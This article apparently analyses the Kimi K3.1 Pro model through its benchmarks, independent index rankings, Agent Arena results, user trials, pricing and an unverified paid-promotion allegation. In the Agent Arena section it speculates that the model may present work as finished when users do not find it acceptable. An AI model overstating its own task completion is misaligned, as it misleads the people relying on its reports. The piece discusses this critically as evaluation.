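K3.1 Pro's Program Bench score of 31.5 depends on the same threshold, while the 77.8 that NVIDIA lists for K3 is almost certainly a raw score. The two are therefore not comparable, and the lower figure does not show that the new model is worse than K3.

Scores on image tests are easier to compare because, in the results Moonshot reported, both models could write Python code to process an image before answering. On MMMU-Pro, a test with university-level questions about diagrams and pictures, the score rose from 83.4 to 90.0. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills that young children have, it rose from 85.7 to 95.4.

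The largest gain was on ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to defeat current models. Moonshot AI reported that K3 solved 41.0 per cent of them and K3.1 Pro 63.0 per cent, counting a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. These gains are notable because Moonshot presented the release mainly as an advance in coding, 3D work and finance. Better coding could explain them without any improvement in vision, because a model that writes better code can crop, enlarge and measure images more skilfully. Without Python, K3 solved only 23.0 per cent of the same puzzles.

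K3.1 Pro scored 51.7 on SWE Marathon, up from K3's 42.0, and 75.5 on DeepSWE, up from 67.5. Differences in testing may account for some of these gains. The K3.1 Pro table specifies version 1.1 of both tests, and Moonshot ran K3 on DeepSWE in its own Kimi Code program but ran K3.1 Pro mostly in Claude Code. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, K3.1 Pro scored 92.1, but K3 had left little room for improvement with a score of 91.2.

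### Kimi Code Bench and the finance tests

Moonshot also tested K3.1 Pro on its own private benchmarks. One of these, Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, tests whether an agent can use its tools over many steps to complete an entire engineering job. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent, up from 55.95 per cent for K3.

A private benchmark's questions are unlikely to have leaked into other companies' training data. But the same company writes the test and trains the model, and its engineers will tend to have similar ideas about what makes a good task for both. Even if no test question appears in training, the model may have practiced on very similar ones.

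Kimi Code Bench 3.0 seems to suit Kimi models. K3 was only 2.55 points behind Opus 5.5 on it, but 14 points behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Astra still beat the Kimi models, coming first with 66.5, and Moonshot published that result. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro was smaller on the older Kimi Code Bench 2.0, from 72.9 to 77.1, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was only a point behind K3.1 Pro at 76.1.

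Moonshot's three internal finance tests are harder to interpret because the results are reported as gains relative to K3's scores. 邹 (2026), in *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports gains of 14 per cent in financial modeling, 20 per cent in financial research and about 4.2 times in business operations. If the business test has a maximum of 100, K3 must have scored below 24 for a 4.2-fold increase to be possible. Rises from 5 to 21 and from 20 to 84 would both fit the claim, but a company could rely on the model for such work only in the second case.

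### The walking simulator and other demonstrations

In Moonshot's most detailed demonstration, K3.1 Pro taught a simulated human body to walk. The model started from human-atlas, an open-source anatomical model with 296 skeletal components (including cartilage) and 402 muscle components. It built a simulator around this body, and software to train a controller (the program that controls when the muscles pull) and test how well the body walked. The project took 167 "missions" and 420 "independent reviews", in Moonshot's terms. At the start the simulated human collapsed within seconds, and by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds with alternating strides.

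K3.1 Pro first tried to improve the arms' movement by changing the reward, the score that the controller learns to maximize. When that failed, it tested the simulator by sending it fixed commands and measuring how the body responded. It found and corrected 36 errors in the moment arms of the shoulder muscles. A moment arm is the distance between a muscle's line of pull and the joint, and it determines how strongly the muscle turns the limb. If the simulator has this distance wrong, the arm will respond wrongly to every command, and a better reward won't fix that. K3.1 Pro then retrained the controller on the corrected body.

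字母榜 credits the discovery to the platform Moonshot uses to check its training tasks, but Moonshot AI says the model itself examined the simulator. The difference matters because the demonstration is mainly meant to show that the model is willing to question a faulty tool. Many agents in the same position would keep changing the reward until they ran out of time.

If K3.1 Pro did all this without help, it can do such work at least some of the time, but the demonstration doesn't show how often. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt at such a project has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a company needs only one success for its announcement. The achievement is more impressive if other copies of the model carried out the 420 reviews than if experts did, since experts may have contributed a good deal of the diagnosis. There is no comparison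 with K3 or Opus 5.5 on the same project, so the demonstration can't show that K3.1 Pro is better at it than they are. Maier calls it "an illustrative anecdote, not a measurement", which seems right. Because both human-atlas and the model's weights are now public, other groups could repeat the project and count the failures.

One hands-on test gives some reason to doubt that K3.1 Pro usually checks its work this carefully. 雷峰网's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 深度实测*, from 1 December 2026, covered tasks from debugging code to 3D printing and found that the model had become better at carrying out work but still had blind spots when judging whether the result was acceptable.

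Moonshot's other demonstrations are mostly games, web pages and 3D scenes that K3.1 Pro made from start to finish. The model can work with the game engines Unity, Unreal Engine and Godot, and it can write scripts that operate the 3D program Blender. 字母榜 tried this with a one-line request for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that encloses a star to collect its energy. K3.1 Pro produced an animated version and added camera movements without being asked. It also turned three pictures into 3D characters and animated them merging into one. One user had the model recreate a Spider-Man game, which took almost 4 million tokens.

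Anyone can see whether such a scene looks good, so these examples are more persuasive than a score from a private test. But an attractive game can still have code that breaks when somebody tries to extend it. BenchCAD is a better guide to the model's 3D ability because it compares the result with a known object. Without tools, K3.1 Pro scored 72.8 per cent, nearly matching Opus's 73.0, but with tools it was 3.5 points behind.

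### The claim about false statements

Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro makes far fewer false statements than K3. Its evidence is an internal hallucination test called Kimi Hallu Bench Hard, which uses questions designed to lead a model into error. The test splits each answer into separate factual claims and measures what share of them are false. 邹 reports that this share fell from 23.4 per cent for K3 to 8.3 per cent for K3.1 Pro.

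Counting individual claims is stricter than marking whole answers, since a mostly correct answer can contain one damaging mistake. With 8.3 per cent of claims false, a K3.1 Pro answer containing 20 claims would have 1.7 false ones on average, compared with 4.7 for K3. If errors occurred independently, 82 per cent of such K3.1 Pro answers would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster, because one wrong assumption leads to several wrong claims, so the actual share would be lower. Moonshot warns, as Maier notes, that the questions are deliberately difficult and that these are not everyday error rates.

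The error rate can also fall without any gain in the model's knowledge. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten obviously true claims cuts the error rate from 20 to 10 per cent but leaves both errors in place. A model can also lower its error rate by declining to answer when its confidence is low. Users often want this, but a model that declines too often is less useful. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires the number of claims per answer and the share of questions each model declined, as well as the error rate.

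K3 had a known problem with hallucination. 字母榜 reports that its rate on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test was 51 per cent, against 39 per cent for the older Kimi K2.6. 字母榜 presents the new model's 8.3 per cent as evidence that Moonshot fixed the problem, but the two tests measure different things. The AA-Omniscience rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A model could make fewer false claims overall and still guess just as often when it doesn't know the answer.

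## Independent benchmark results

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro fourth on its Intelligence Index at launch, with a score of 55, 11 points above K3. About half of that gain came from a single test. Within a week, the firm replaced the index with a harder version, on which the same model scored 46.

### How the Intelligence Index works

The index is a weighted average of test results, on a scale from 0 to 100. K3.1 Pro's launch score comes from version 4.3.2, which combined ten tests. Artificial Analysis announced the weights in September 2026 with version 4.3 and did not change them in the two small updates that followed.

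| Test | What the model has to do | Weight (per cent) | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce the files for long business projects from thousands of source documents | 15 | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing | 15 | Yes |
| GDPval-AA | Do tasks from real professional jobs | 10 | No |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 10 | No |
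| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete realistic jobs by typing commands | 10 | No |
| SciCode | Write Python code for scientific problems | 10 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions, without tools | 10 | No |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 10 | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office work across several business programs | 5 | Yes |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long texts | 5 | No |

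Artificial Analysis runs all ten tests itself, but outside groups wrote most of them. AutomationBench, for example, comes from the software company Zapier, and GDP.pdf from the data company Surge AI. According to the firm's published methodology, every model gets the same prompts, and reasoning models may write as many tokens as their developers allow. The firm retries requests that fail for technical reasons up to 30 times, so these failures rarely count as wrong answers.

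On Terminal-Bench, automatic checks determine whether the model completed the task. On AutomationBench, a program inspects the simulated business software after each task. The score is the share of objectives the model achieved, or zero if the model did anything it was supposed to avoid. For Humanity's Last Exam, a small OpenAI model compares each answer with the correct one.

Tasks in GDPval and AA-Briefcase have no single correct answer, so a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compares pairs of submissions for the same task. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo scores, in which only the differences are meaningful. The firm uses three judges because a model may prefer work that resembles its own. Moonshot has no model on the panel, so any remaining bias of this kind would probably lower K3.1 Pro's scores.

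The last column of the table matters because a developer can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. Tests with private tasks or answers made up 45 per cent of the index. The index mainly tests English text, so it is a poor guide to how well K3.1 Pro works in Chinese.

### Which models ranked higher at launch

Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro fourth of 215 entries, with a score of 55 against a median of 27 for comparable models. Willison gave the main rivals' scores on the same day as 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Fourth place means that three entries were ahead of K3.1 Pro, though Willison wrote that only Opus 5.5 was.

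Both can be true if Opus 5.5 took more than one place. Artificial Analysis lists a model separately for each reasoning setting, and Opus 5.5 has five.

The other likely candidate is a Meta model with two similarly named versions, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Franzen wrote that K3.1 Pro had overtaken Muse Wonder but was slightly behind Muse Wonder Full on GDPval. On the revised index a week later, Muse Wonder Full scored 50, K3.1 Pro 46 and Muse Wonder 43. K3.1 Pro therefore probably ranked between the two versions at launch as well, below Muse Wonder Full and one or two settings of Opus 5.5.

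The two-point lead over Fable 5.1, Astra and Argon is small but probably not due to chance. Artificial Analysis estimates that the index is accurate to within about 1 per cent, based on more than ten repeated runs of certain models. That estimate covers only random variation between runs, not the choice of tests and weights, which turned out to matter far more.

### Where the 11 points came from

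A test's contribution to the rise is the change in its score multiplied by its weight. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3 scored 12.6 per cent and K3.1 Pro scored 67.2 per cent. At a weight of 10 per cent, this gain of 54.6 percentage points adds 5.5 points to the index.

The table repeats the calculation for each test with published scores for both models. Elo scores first have to be converted to the 0–100 scale. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. The GDPval figures use the same conversion, which is an assumption.

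| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.6 | 67.2 | 5.5 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1,534 | 1,846 | 1.6 |
| GDP.pdf | 22 | 31 | 0.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 58 | 73 | 0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47 | 52 | 0.5 |
| CritPt | 23 | 25 | 0.2 |
| SciCode | 59 | 61 | 0.2 |

These seven tests account for about 9.6 points. AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR must have supplied the remaining 1.4 or so, though they carry 35 per cent of the weight. (The remainder is approximate because both totals are rounded.)

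K3.1 Pro improved most on multi-step tasks that use tools and least on answering hard questions. That fits Moonshot's method, since more reinforcement learning gives a model practice at carrying out tasks but adds little to its knowledge from pretraining.

The 312-point rise on GDPval is a larger improvement than its 1.6-point contribution to the index suggests. Under the usual Elo formula, the higher-rated model's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings. For d = 312 this gives 86 per cent, so the judges would prefer K3.1 Pro's work to K3's about six times out of seven. The figure is approximate because Artificial Analysis also adjusts the ratings for each judge's reliability.

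K3.1 Pro scored higher than K3 while producing fewer tokens. It used 150 million over the whole index, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* gives 160 million for K3. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that K3, in turn, used 21 per cent fewer output tokens than Kimi K2.6.

Private tests carry 45 per cent of the weight but contributed only about two of the 11 points. Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro on tasks that closely resemble the public ones, which would raise its scores on those tests more than its general ability. The difference could also reflect how much room K3 had to improve on each test. It had by far the most on Terminal-Bench, which is public, while CritPt is private and so difficult that even Opus 5.5 solves only 32 per cent of it.

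AutomationBench is the best evidence that the improvement is real. Artificial Analysis runs 657 tasks that Zapier has kept private, and K3.1 Pro scored 73 per cent on them, a gain of 15 percentage points. It beat every rival with a published score, including Opus 5.5 at 70 per cent and Astra, which had 68.5 per cent in September. Partly completed tasks earn partial credit, so a score of 73 per cent doesn't mean that the model finished 73 per cent of the tasks. Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6 per cent of them.

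### The Terminal-Bench results

Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis measured 67.2 per cent. Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at each of the test's 66 tasks, and K3.1 Pro succeeded in 133 of its 198 attempts. If Moonshot also made three attempts per task, its score corresponds to 130 successes, three fewer than in Artificial Analysis's test.

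Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, because two sets of 198 attempts would often differ by two or three percentage points. Artificial Analysis also used mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple open-source agent, whereas Moonshot ran most of its tests in Claude Code, though K3.1 Pro seems to do about equally well in both.

K3's score of 12.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, or 25 successes, is more puzzling. Artificial Analysis lists K3 at 85.0 per cent on the previous version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The new tasks are harder for every model, but K3 did far worse on them than its overall ability would suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, only three points more than K3, but solved 39.9 per cent of the new tasks.

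A specific problem probably lowered K3's score. The new version of the benchmark has harder tasks and different limits on the time and computing power allowed for each one, and Artificial Analysis also switched from the agent program Terminus 2 to mini-swe-agent. K3 is slow, so it may have run out of time, or it may have handled the new program badly. If K3 had matched Sol's 39.9 per cent, its index score would have been almost 47 and K3.1 Pro's gain about 8 points instead of 11.

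The cause may not matter much to somebody choosing a model. A model that fails because it is slow or cannot work with common agent software is less useful, and Moonshot fixed the problem. But K3's starting score was unusually low, so the 11-point gain may overstate how much more capable reinforcement learning made the model.

How K3.1 Pro compares with the models just below it also depends on Terminal-Bench. In September, when the index was at version 4.3, Astra scored 59.1 per cent on the test and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0. If Terminal-Bench is left out and the other nine tests are rescaled to 100, the totals are about 53.6 for K3.1 Pro, 53.1 for Fable 5.1 and 52.3 for Astra. Because the published totals are rounded to whole numbers, the gap between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 is then too small to rank one above the other.

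### Comparison with the leading closed models

In Franzen's figures, K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench (73 per cent to 70) and GDP.pdf (31 to 26), but trails it on Humanity's Last Exam (52 to 61) and CritPt (25 to 32). On GDPval, Opus has 1,866 Elo points, 20 more than K3.1 Pro, which means judges would prefer Opus's work in only about 53 per cent of comparisons.

Weighted as in the index, these results put Opus ahead by about one point. Adding Terminal-Bench narrows that lead, because K3.1 Pro had the top score there. Most of Opus's three-point lead on the index must therefore come from the other four tests: SciCode, AA-LCR, and the more heavily weighted AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience. On ability, a company has some reason to prefer K3.1 Pro as an agent for business software, and a stronger reason to prefer Opus for accurate answers to difficult academic questions.

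GDP.pdf shows that even the best models are far from reliable at working with documents. It has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion experts wrote for the task. K3.1 Pro scored 31 per cent, a strong result by this standard. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 33.2 per cent for Astra, the leader in early September, and 26.2 per cent for Fable 5.1.

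Gemini 4 Argon tied with Astra and Fable 5.1 at launch, two points behind K3.1 Pro. On the next version of the index, it scored 50 and K3.1 Pro scored 46.

### The revised index

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0 in the last days of October. Its *LLM Leaderboard* already showed K3.1 Pro at 46 on 30 October, a week after the model's launch.

The revision was not a response to K3.1 Pro. In September the firm had described version 4.3 as a step towards version 5, and said it wanted tasks closer to real work, more private questions to prevent gaming, and tests that the best models were not already close to mastering. K3's score had fallen in the same way, from 57 in July to 44 by October.

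Version 5.0 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It drops GDPval, SciCode and AA-LCR, halves the weight of GDP.pdf, and replaces Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt with revised selections of questions. Two new tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode 2.0, each make up 15 per cent of the score. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 research tasks that a model carries out in a terminal. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes FrontierCode 2.0 as 132 private tasks in real open-source projects, graded on whether the project's maintainers would accept the model's change.

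The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Version 4.3.2, at launch | Version 5.0, 30 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 49 | −4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |

K3.1 Pro went from two points ahead of Astra to 11 behind, a swing of 13 points. Terminal-Bench-Science probably accounts for about a third of it. K3.1 Pro trailed Astra by 30 points on that test in Moonshot's own table, and at a weight of 15 per cent, a deficit of that size would add 4.5 points to the gap on the index. The revision also removed GDPval, one of K3.1 Pro's best tests.

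Raschka (2026) warns that a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests as much as from the models. K3's results show how large this effect can be. It scored 46.9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam but only 26.9 on HLE-Diamond, the revised selection. Its CritPt score rose from 23.4 to 40.5, even though the new version uses what its creators call the hard subset.

K3 has no published version 5 score at its maximum reasoning setting, only a 17 at the low setting, but its results on individual tests allow a rough estimate. Subtracting the dropped tests' contribution from 44 and adding K3's results on the new tests gives about 30. The FrontierCode result used here is from the low setting because no other is available. By this estimate, K3.1 Pro scores around 16 points higher than K3, compared with 11 points higher on the older version.

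On the revised index, K3.1 Pro is further ahead of K3 but also further behind the best closed models. The new tests give a lot of weight to long technical work in a terminal. K3 was very poor at this and scored 8.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science. K3.1 Pro is much better but still well short of Opus and Astra.

The right benchmark weights depend on how the model will be used, so neither version is correct for everyone. A scientific-computing team should pay more attention to version 5, and a company automating office work could reasonably give AutomationBench and GDPval more weight than either version does. But a ranking that puts K3.1 Pro above Astra one week and 11 points below it the next is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable in general.

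### Where K3.1 Pro ranks now

K3.1 Pro's score has stayed at 46 since the revision, but the models above it have changed. On 4 November, Artificial Analysis had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 60 points, followed by Opus 5.5 with 59 and Astra with 57. A minor update that month, version 5.0.1, changed only the grading of the physics test. By 23 November, the top five in the ranking from Artificial Analysis were:

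- Claude Fable 5.2, with 65 points
- GPT-6.2 Astra, with 62
- Gemini 4 Neon, with 61
- Gemini 4 Carbon, with 60
- Claude Opus 5.5, with 59

K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth when each model is counted once, at its best setting. The top three models were all released after it. Gemini 4 Neon scored only slightly higher than Carbon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as part of Google's increasingly rapid series of releases. Fable 5.2, however, scored six points higher than the best Anthropic model available a month earlier.

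Some later reports mix figures from different dates. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) gives K3.1 Pro a score of about 46 to 47 and says that it at times ranked fourth, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on version 4.3.2, but there it scored 55, three points behind the leader. The 11 to 12 point gap roughly fits the ranking at the end of October, and by 23 November it had grown to 19 points.

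K3.1 Pro's position was much stronger among open-weight models. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, K3.1 Pro was 13 points ahead of the next best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 33. GLM-5.3 followed with 32.

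## Evidence from real use, and the paid-promotion allegation

K3.1 Pro also leads the open-weight models in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do on users' own tasks. It ranks lower there than on the Intelligence Index, where it came fourth at launch. When Moonshot published the weights in early November, K3.1 Pro was 13th in Agent Arena, behind twelve closed models.

### How Agent Arena works

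Unlike a fixed test, Agent Arena lets people bring their own tasks and object or change direction while the agent works. These tasks usually have no correct answer to check against, so Arena relies on the user's reactions and on failed commands.

Because the tasks differ, comparing success rates directly could mislead. A strong model might finish 60 per cent of hard jobs and 90 per cent of easy ones, while a weaker model finishes 40 and 85 per cent. If hard jobs make up four fifths of the strong model's sessions but only one fifth of the weaker model's, the strong model will finish 66 per cent of its jobs and the weaker one 76 per cent, only because people gave the strong model harder work.

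Arena deals with this by assigning models to sessions at random, so every model gets roughly the same mix of jobs. With equal numbers of hard and easy jobs, the strong model in the example would lead by 75 per cent to 62.5.

Arena publishes the result as a "net improvement" over the average model, so a model's figure can fall just because better competitors arrive. In July, *Kimi K3 (Max) Claims Top Spot Among Open-Weight Models*, on the website 0dev, gave K3's net improvement as 9.75 per cent. By November it was 0.9 per cent. Stronger competitors probably explain most of the fall, although Arena may also have changed its method.

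### K3.1 Pro's results

The table gives the November figures from 问舟, in per cent relative to the average model. A dash marks a figure or rank missing from the article.

| Measure | K3 | K3.1 Pro | K3.1 Pro's rank among open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall net improvement | +0.9 | +5.1 | 1st |
| Bash reliability (commands that run without errors) | −4.5 | +7.9 | 1st |
| Praise versus complaints | +1.3 | +7.7 | – |
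| Steerability (response to the user's corrections) | – | +6.5 | 1st |
| Confirmed success (the user says the task is done) | – | +3.9 | 4th |

K3.1 Pro also ranked first among open-weight models in each of Arena's three categories of use: work, coding and chat.

The largest known gain over K3, 12.4 points, is in running commands. K3 evidently had trouble with commands in ordinary sessions as well as on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where its very low score might have come from a time limit or a poor fit with one agent program. K3.1 Pro's improvement is therefore not just a product of the benchmark. However, a failed command doesn't always mean failed work. Careful programmers often run a test that they expect to fail, and an agent that does the same will look less reliable.

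K3.1 Pro is weakest on confirmed success, arguably the measure closest to what users want, and three other open-weight models beat it there. Some satisfied users leave without saying that the job is done, but that should affect every model. K3.1 Pro may also present work as finished when the user does not find it acceptable, which would fit the blind spots 雷峰网 found in the model's judgment of its own results.

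The four component figures average 6.5, higher than the overall 5.1. Either Arena gives confirmed success extra weight, or the total includes something else on which K3.1 Pro did worse. That could be the rate of tool hallucinations, such as calls to tools that don't exist, which 0dev mentioned in its July report on K3.

The reliability of these figures depends on how the 17,500 sessions were divided among the models. If K3.1 Pro handled all of them, chance would rarely shift a simple success rate by more than one percentage point. If 30 models shared them equally, each would have about 580 sessions, and chance could shift the rate by up to four points. K3.1 Pro's overall lead over K3 is about that large, and an error of that size could easily place a model several ranks too high or too low.

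### Why K3.1 Pro ranks lower in use

Much of the difference between fourth and 13th comes from comparing different dates and different sets of tests. The three models ahead of K3.1 Pro at launch were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full, according to 虎嗅网 and *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026). When the Agent Arena result appeared, the revised Intelligence Index already had at least six models ahead of K3.1 Pro. By 23 November it had eleven, which put K3.1 Pro 12th on the index, close to its 13th place in real use on Agent Arena. The two rankings may also count models differently, because Agent Arena lists K3.1 Pro under its "Max" setting and some of the twelve entries above it could be the same model at different settings.

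The other explanations are conjecture. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, asked people on the social network X for their impressions of K3.1 Pro and got mixed replies. In a podcast two days after the launch, he suggested that the model might be "a tiny bit RL fried", meaning that too much reinforcement learning may have made it very good at the kinds of tasks it practiced and less dependable elsewhere. K3 had seemed to him to have too little post-training.

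The uneven benchmark scores fit Lambert's suggestion, but the Agent Arena figures give some reason to doubt it. If the extra training had made the model worse for everyday work, users should have complained more about K3.1 Pro than about K3. Instead, the balance of praise and complaints improved by 6.4 points. Overtraining could still help explain why K3.1 Pro trails closed models in real use even though it beats them on some tests.

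Speed is another possible cause. 송 (2026), in an article for the Korean news site Wikitree, describes the model as slow and its answers as long. Benchmarks usually ignore the wait if the model meets the time limit, but a person may give up or complain. Arena could test this explanation by ranking both the ordinary version and the Highspeed version, which Moonshot says is just as intelligent. Any large difference between them would probably come from speed.

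K3.1 Pro may also be inconsistent. The data company Toloka found this problem in K3, which ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, a combination of two tests of agents. Toloka has 834 private business tasks from seven industries, and it gave K3 the same task five times, checking the resulting database each time. K3 often solved a task once but not five times in a row. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would succeed five times in a row only 33 per cent of the time. An average score doesn't show this weakness, but a company that uses the model every day will notice it. K3.1 Pro may be more consistent than K3 because of its added training.

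### What practitioners tried

杳晦, an independent developer, ran the longest trial by a named user. China Entrepreneur magazine interviewed her for an article that 虎嗅网 republished. She asked K3.1 Pro to build a desktop program from scratch, with an interface that combined rococo, Monet and the art nouveau painter Mucha. The model worked for about six hours and completed ten tasks. It found and edited the pictures itself and wrote the interface and the code behind it.

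K3.1 Pro also ran into three problems: incompatible versions of software components, files in the wrong place, and a failed download of a program it needed for the launch. It found the cause of each and fixed it. 杳晦 said the model saved her effort by noticing and repairing errors without her watching every step. Her account is consistent with the improvement in Agent Arena's command figures, but it covers a single project and doesn't compare K3.1 Pro with any other model.

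Willison's trial was much smaller. He asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code, so the model had to work out where the wheels, legs and pedals go. He ran the request at all three reasoning settings and repeated it with K3. He called the drawing from the highest setting "pretty solid", with a good frame and the feet on the pedals, but both legs were on the same side of the bicycle. He published the exact command, so anyone can repeat the trial. The request is so well known that developers could train for it, and one drawing per setting is weak evidence of the model's usual quality.

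*技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes five creative tasks in Kimi's desktop app, and its mixed results are more informative:

- A short video of a smiling pelican cycling along a coast at sunset came out well on the first attempt.
- A 3D mechanical keyboard also needed no reworking, and its exploded and see-through views worked.
- A website on the history of art began with 13 artists and 14 works, and its pictures changed about three seconds after the text. A revision expanded it to 30 of each and put Western and East Asian art on separate tracks.
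- An old Suzhou courtyard looked like toy blocks at first. The second version had a fan floating in the air and loquats stuck in the tree's roots, and the third, made from a reference photo, still had stones that looked like foam.
- A scene from *Peach Blossom Spring*, a classical Chinese tale about a hidden valley, missed the story's atmosphere twice. It improved considerably only after the testers supplied another creator's finished video to copy.

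K3.1 Pro did best when the request described an object with definite parts, and it struggled more when success depended on mood and taste. One would expect this from reinforcement learning, which works most easily on results that a program can check. But five tasks are too few to establish the pattern, and the testers did not give the same requests to a competing model.

Some users' experiences also support the complaint about speed. The DoNews column mentions a user who waited 1 hour 47 minutes for a pelican drawing. A developer quoted by China Entrepreneur ran one task on both models and counted about 1.44 million tokens for K3.1 Pro and 610,000 for K3. But Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro used slightly fewer tokens than K3 across the Intelligence Index. Differences in agent software may explain the conflict, because some programs start several helper agents for one request and each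 uses tokens.

Neumyor, a doctoral student at Beihang University who studies agents, told the magazine that K3.1 Pro judges the limits of its own ability more accurately than any other Chinese model. He gave no test results to support this, and 雷峰网's finding about blind spots is evidence against it.

### The paid-promotion allegation

On 24 October, the day after the launch, an X user called Elshayib alleged that Moonshot was paying people outside China to promote K3.1 Pro and telling them not to disclose it. The evidence was a screenshot of what appeared to be instructions for these creators. According to DoNews, Elshayib said that creators had to submit their posts for approval and leave off X's "Paid Partnership" label. The instructions also included suggested wording that compared Kimi with Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen's report the same evening, which called it an "alleged paid influencer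 scandal", brought the allegation to a wider audience but added no second source for the document.

Lambert said on 25 October that, as far as he knew, nobody had corroborated the screenshot. Four days later, the DoNews column still described the document as unverified and could not establish whether it came from Moonshot or an outside agency. An agency might have written such instructions without Moonshot's approval, but Moonshot would still bear some responsibility if it paid for the campaign. Moonshot had not responded to the allegation by 30 October, according to China Entrepreneur. Its silence is weak evidence either way, since companies often decline to comment on both true and false accusations. A second creator with the same instructions, or a record of payment, would make the allegation much stronger.

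X then penalized several accounts that had posted about K3.1 Pro. It penalized two posts by Lumina, who reviews AI models and denies having had any arrangement with Moonshot. Lumina reports having tried the model through Arena before its release, without payment or early access from Moonshot. Other users said they had to add the paid-partnership label before they could recover their accounts or appeal, and some then deleted the posts so that followers would not think they had taken money. X's rules require the label on paid posts, but by 29 October X had not explained why it acted against these accounts. If Lumina is telling the truth, X penalized at least some unpaid posts, so its penalties are poor evidence that Moonshot paid anyone.

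Undisclosed promotion is a wider problem in the industry. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in April, Nikita Bier of X publicly asked the American AI company Perplexity to stop "undisclosed promotion campaigns". Lambert believes that many companies do the same and that none should. His co-host, Florian Brand, said that some launches, including American ones, show obvious signs of artificial support, such as thousands of reposts but only a few hundred likes. This makes the allegation against Moonshot more plausible, but it is not direct evidence about this campaign.

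If the allegation is true, it mainly weakens enthusiastic posts from the launch week as evidence, including attractive demonstrations whose creators may have shown only the best of many attempts. It doesn't affect Artificial Analysis's scores, which come from the firm's own tests. Agent Arena is also fairly well protected because, although publicity may bring in more users, random assignment spreads them across all the models.

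The allegation matters more for results that only Moonshot has reported, such as those from its private finance and hallucination tests. A company willing to hide payments for praise might also be selective about the results it publishes. But those results needed outside confirmation even before the allegation.

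## Prices, the Highspeed version and Kimi's own products

Through Moonshot's API, K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, and slightly more than a third as much per task on Artificial Analysis's tests. The Highspeed version costs the same per token as Opus 5.5.

### The price list

Moonshot charges a higher price for output, the tokens the model writes, than for input, the tokens it reads. Output includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Input costs much less if it is cached, meaning the server recently processed the same text and kept the result.

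The prices for both versions of K3.1 Pro come from Franzen, those for K3 from Kimi's developer documentation, and those for Opus from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. The first three columns of figures are in dollars per million tokens. The last column is the cost of one job with 50,000 new input tokens, 150,000 cached input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, excluding any charge for writing to the cache.

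| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.33 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.63 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.63 |

On the standard version, the job costs 10 cents for new input, 3 cents for cached input and 20 cents for output. Highspeed doubles the cost of new input to 20 cents and of output to 40 cents.

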